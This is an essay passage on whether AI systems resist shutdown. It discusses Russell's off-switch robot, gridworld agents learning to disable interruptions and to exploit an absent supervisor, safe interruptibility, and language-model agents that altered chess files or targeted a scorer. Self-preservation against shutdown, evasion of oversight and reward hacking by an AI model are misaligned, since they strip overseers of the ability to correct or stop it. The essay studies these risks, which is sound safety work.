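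AlphaZero would benefit from some of the things Omohundro expected his robot to steal, since more computing power would allow longer searches. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and warns against inferring the second from the first. Catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad doubts these inferences because agents usually care about several things. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. AlphaZero has no competing values to stop it from seeking power. It doesn't seek power because, without a model of itself, it can't represent the benefit of having more computing power.

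### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, includes the missing step in the problem itself. In his slides, a robot reasons that it must fetch the coffee, that it can't if it is dead, and that it must therefore disable its off switch. He gave a mathematical version in an online exchange with other researchers, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In that version, the robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee, a human may switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that disables the human.

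Suppose the coffee is worth 10 points and there is a 1 per cent chance that the human will switch the robot off. Leaving the human alone is worth 9.9 points on average, and pressing the button is worth 10. Pressing the button is better whenever the chance of being switched off is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a wish to survive.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought designers would have to be very stupid to leave safeguards out of the objective. A penalty of 1 point for pressing the button would be enough in this example, because pressing it would then be worth only 9 points. But if the chance of shutdown rose above 10 per cent, the robot would still press it, so the designers have to choose a penalty large enough for situations they may not foresee.

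The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is rarely the best plan, because other people may retaliate. Russell answered that he had only described the best policy for the problem as he defined it. LeCun had cited Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks as evidence that people can correct such mistakes. Russell was less confident that designers would get the objective right, and pointed out that Facebook had once maximised clicks.

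Russell's remedy is to make the robot uncertain about what people want. If a person then reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the robot's plan is a bad one, so the robot has a reason to let the person switch it off. To reason this way, the robot needs to represent shutdown and what it reveals about the person's wishes. AlphaZero does not resist shutdown because it represents neither.

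LeCun and Zador's objections do not challenge the assumption that the robot's decision problem includes the human and the switch. However, Russell's conclusion is about which policy is best, regardless of how the robot finds it, so a robot with no model of the switch could reach the same policy by trial and error.

### Learning to disable an off switch

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested this with an agent that moves around a small grid. The agent receives 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every step. The direct route passes through a cell that traps the agent half the time, as if an operator had interrupted it. A trapped agent stays there, still losing a point per step, until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button on a longer route disables the interruption.

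According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route takes 8 steps and the route by the button takes 12, which gives the following rewards:

| Route | Without an interruption | With an interruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | −100 | −29 |
| By the button | 38 | Cannot happen | 38 |

The agent therefore earns 67 points more on average by pressing the button. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that would neither seek nor avoid interruptions, so they used a separate safety score that counted only uninterrupted episodes. The direct route is better by 4 points on that score.

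Two kinds of agent trained for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy according to the rewards its own behaviour earns, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of the Q-learning used in the pricing experiments, ignored the interruptions.

A2C did not need to represent the cell as an off switch. Early in training, it moved partly at random and tended to earn more in episodes in which it crossed the button, so training made those moves more likely. If the cell had been a patch of glue and the button had released a solvent, the rewards would have been the same, and A2C would have learned the same behavior. An agent can resist interruption without any model of itself as a system that people oversee.

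Pausing the agent's learning during an interruption is not enough to solve this. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that a robot whose trial ends when someone presses the stop button still misses the reward it would have earned afterwards. Blocking the button or the person lengthens the trial and raises the total reward.

Leike and colleagues found a similar result with supervision. In another grid, a shortcut was punished only when a supervisor was present. This was the case in half the episodes, and the agent's input showed whether the supervisor was there. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. They could have learned the same apparent evasion of oversight if a traffic light had shown when the shortcut would be punished.

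The agent's experience limits such habits. In a further test, the agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. When the researchers moved the bridge by one cell, both agents performed very badly, sometimes walking straight into the lava. An agent like this would probably not find a way around an unfamiliar off switch. A planner that represented shutdown as a threat to its goal could find one on its first attempt, so the self-model matters most for new forms of resistance.

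### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

Rainbow's indifference follows from how Q-learning calculates values. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong call a learning agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions, however frequent, don't stop it from learning the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and people then have to stop the robot and carry it in. Suppose that sorting earns 6 points, a completed trip earns 10 and an interrupted trip earns nothing. Two standard learning algorithms value the trip differently:

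- Sarsa learns from the action that actually comes next, even if the operator forced it. It values the trip at 5, the average of 10 and 0, so the robot learns to stay indoors.
- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available outside, which is to carry on with the job. It values the trip at 10, so the robot keeps going out.

A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. After an interruption, the modified version learns from the action its own policy would have chosen. Rainbow also needed a correction in the grid, where the interruption replaced its move left with a move up into a wall. The software had to record the move up, because otherwise Rainbow would have learned that moving left often fails and would have undervalued the corridor.

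These results hold only if the agent still explores enough between interruptions to learn the task, and if the interruption takes the form of an action forced on the agent. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, such as A2C, can easily be made safe in this way, though Leike and colleagues say a simple modification sometimes works.

Orseau and Armstrong also proved that high intelligence does not rule out safe interruptibility. They used an ideal agent related to AIXI. Unlike AIXI, it learns to act optimally, on average over time, in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. With minor changes, it remains safely interruptible. They present this as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

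But ignoring interruptions can make an agent less useful. If operators stop a robot at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish its work or put down its load beforehand. A robot that acts as though nobody will ever stop it has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong write that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution, since the robot has to plan for them without trying to prevent them.

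An agent may also accept interruption by mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the off-switch grid without explaining its purpose. A version of Qwen3 scored 41.3 on the safety measure, close to the 42 points for the direct route. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. When the cell stopped it, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". A model that read the grid correctly might have behaved less safely.

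### Considering a rogue option

In a later essay on the alignment problem, Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI must meet to seek power deliberately. It must be able to plan, its plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to them long enough to carry them out. It must also consider a *rogue* plan, his term for a plan to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways. Considering such a plan requires strategic awareness.

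AlphaZero plans only over chess positions, so its search never includes a rogue option. It also fails Carlsmith's conditions on motivation, because its goal concerns the result of one game rather than the wider world, and its planning extends no further than the end of that game. Adding information about its off switch would therefore not be enough to turn it into Omohundro's robot.

An AI with the necessary knowledge may still not consider a rogue option, or may consider one and reject it. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal from her company. She weighs the money against how satisfied she is with her present life, her dislike of lying and stealing, and the chance of getting caught. Like Thorstad, he thinks people have often been too quick to infer from the usefulness of power that an AI would seek it. He grants that the inference is easier if a superintelligent AI could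 take over with very little risk of failure.

Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from systems that "aren't dangerous in this way". These include systems that lack the relevant strategic or situational awareness, systems that do not plan coherently, and systems that care only about the near future. A missing self-model is therefore one of several possible safeguards.

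Some language-model agents already consider options outside the task their designers defined. Bondarenko and colleagues reported in 2025 that language-model agents tasked with winning at chess sometimes altered the game's files instead of playing. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed driven mainly by understanding its scorer. These agents could reason about and act on files and scorers, neither of which AlphaZero represents. Neither finding shows that the agents wanted to avoid shutdown.

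### Harm without deliberate resistance

A system that never considers a rogue option can still do harm if somebody misuses it. In the exchange with Russell and LeCun, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worried that a single person could use AI stupidly or greedily, and noted that this danger does not depend on superintelligence. A drone controller like Swift lacks situational awareness. It has no information about what its drone is carrying or why, so it would fly the same course for a racing team or for someone planning an attack.

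A system can also pursue the wrong objective without resisting correction. Russell described Facebook's platform as "not super-smart" but "super-powerful", because it reaches billions of people for hours every day. An algorithm that maximised clicks could affect all of them without having a model of the company that ran it. Its operators could switch it off, but they would first have to notice the harm and decide that it justified stopping the algorithm.

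Systems can also produce a result together that none of them represents. The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment kept prices high without communicating or modelling each other's beliefs. Resistance to shutdown could arise similarly. Suppose one module in a company's planning software learns to predict late deliveries from the calendar, and another rearranges the calendar to reduce the predicted delays. If deliveries are late whenever the software is offline for maintenance, the second module will keep postponing the maintenance. Neither module has to represent that the calendar entry refers to the software it is part of.
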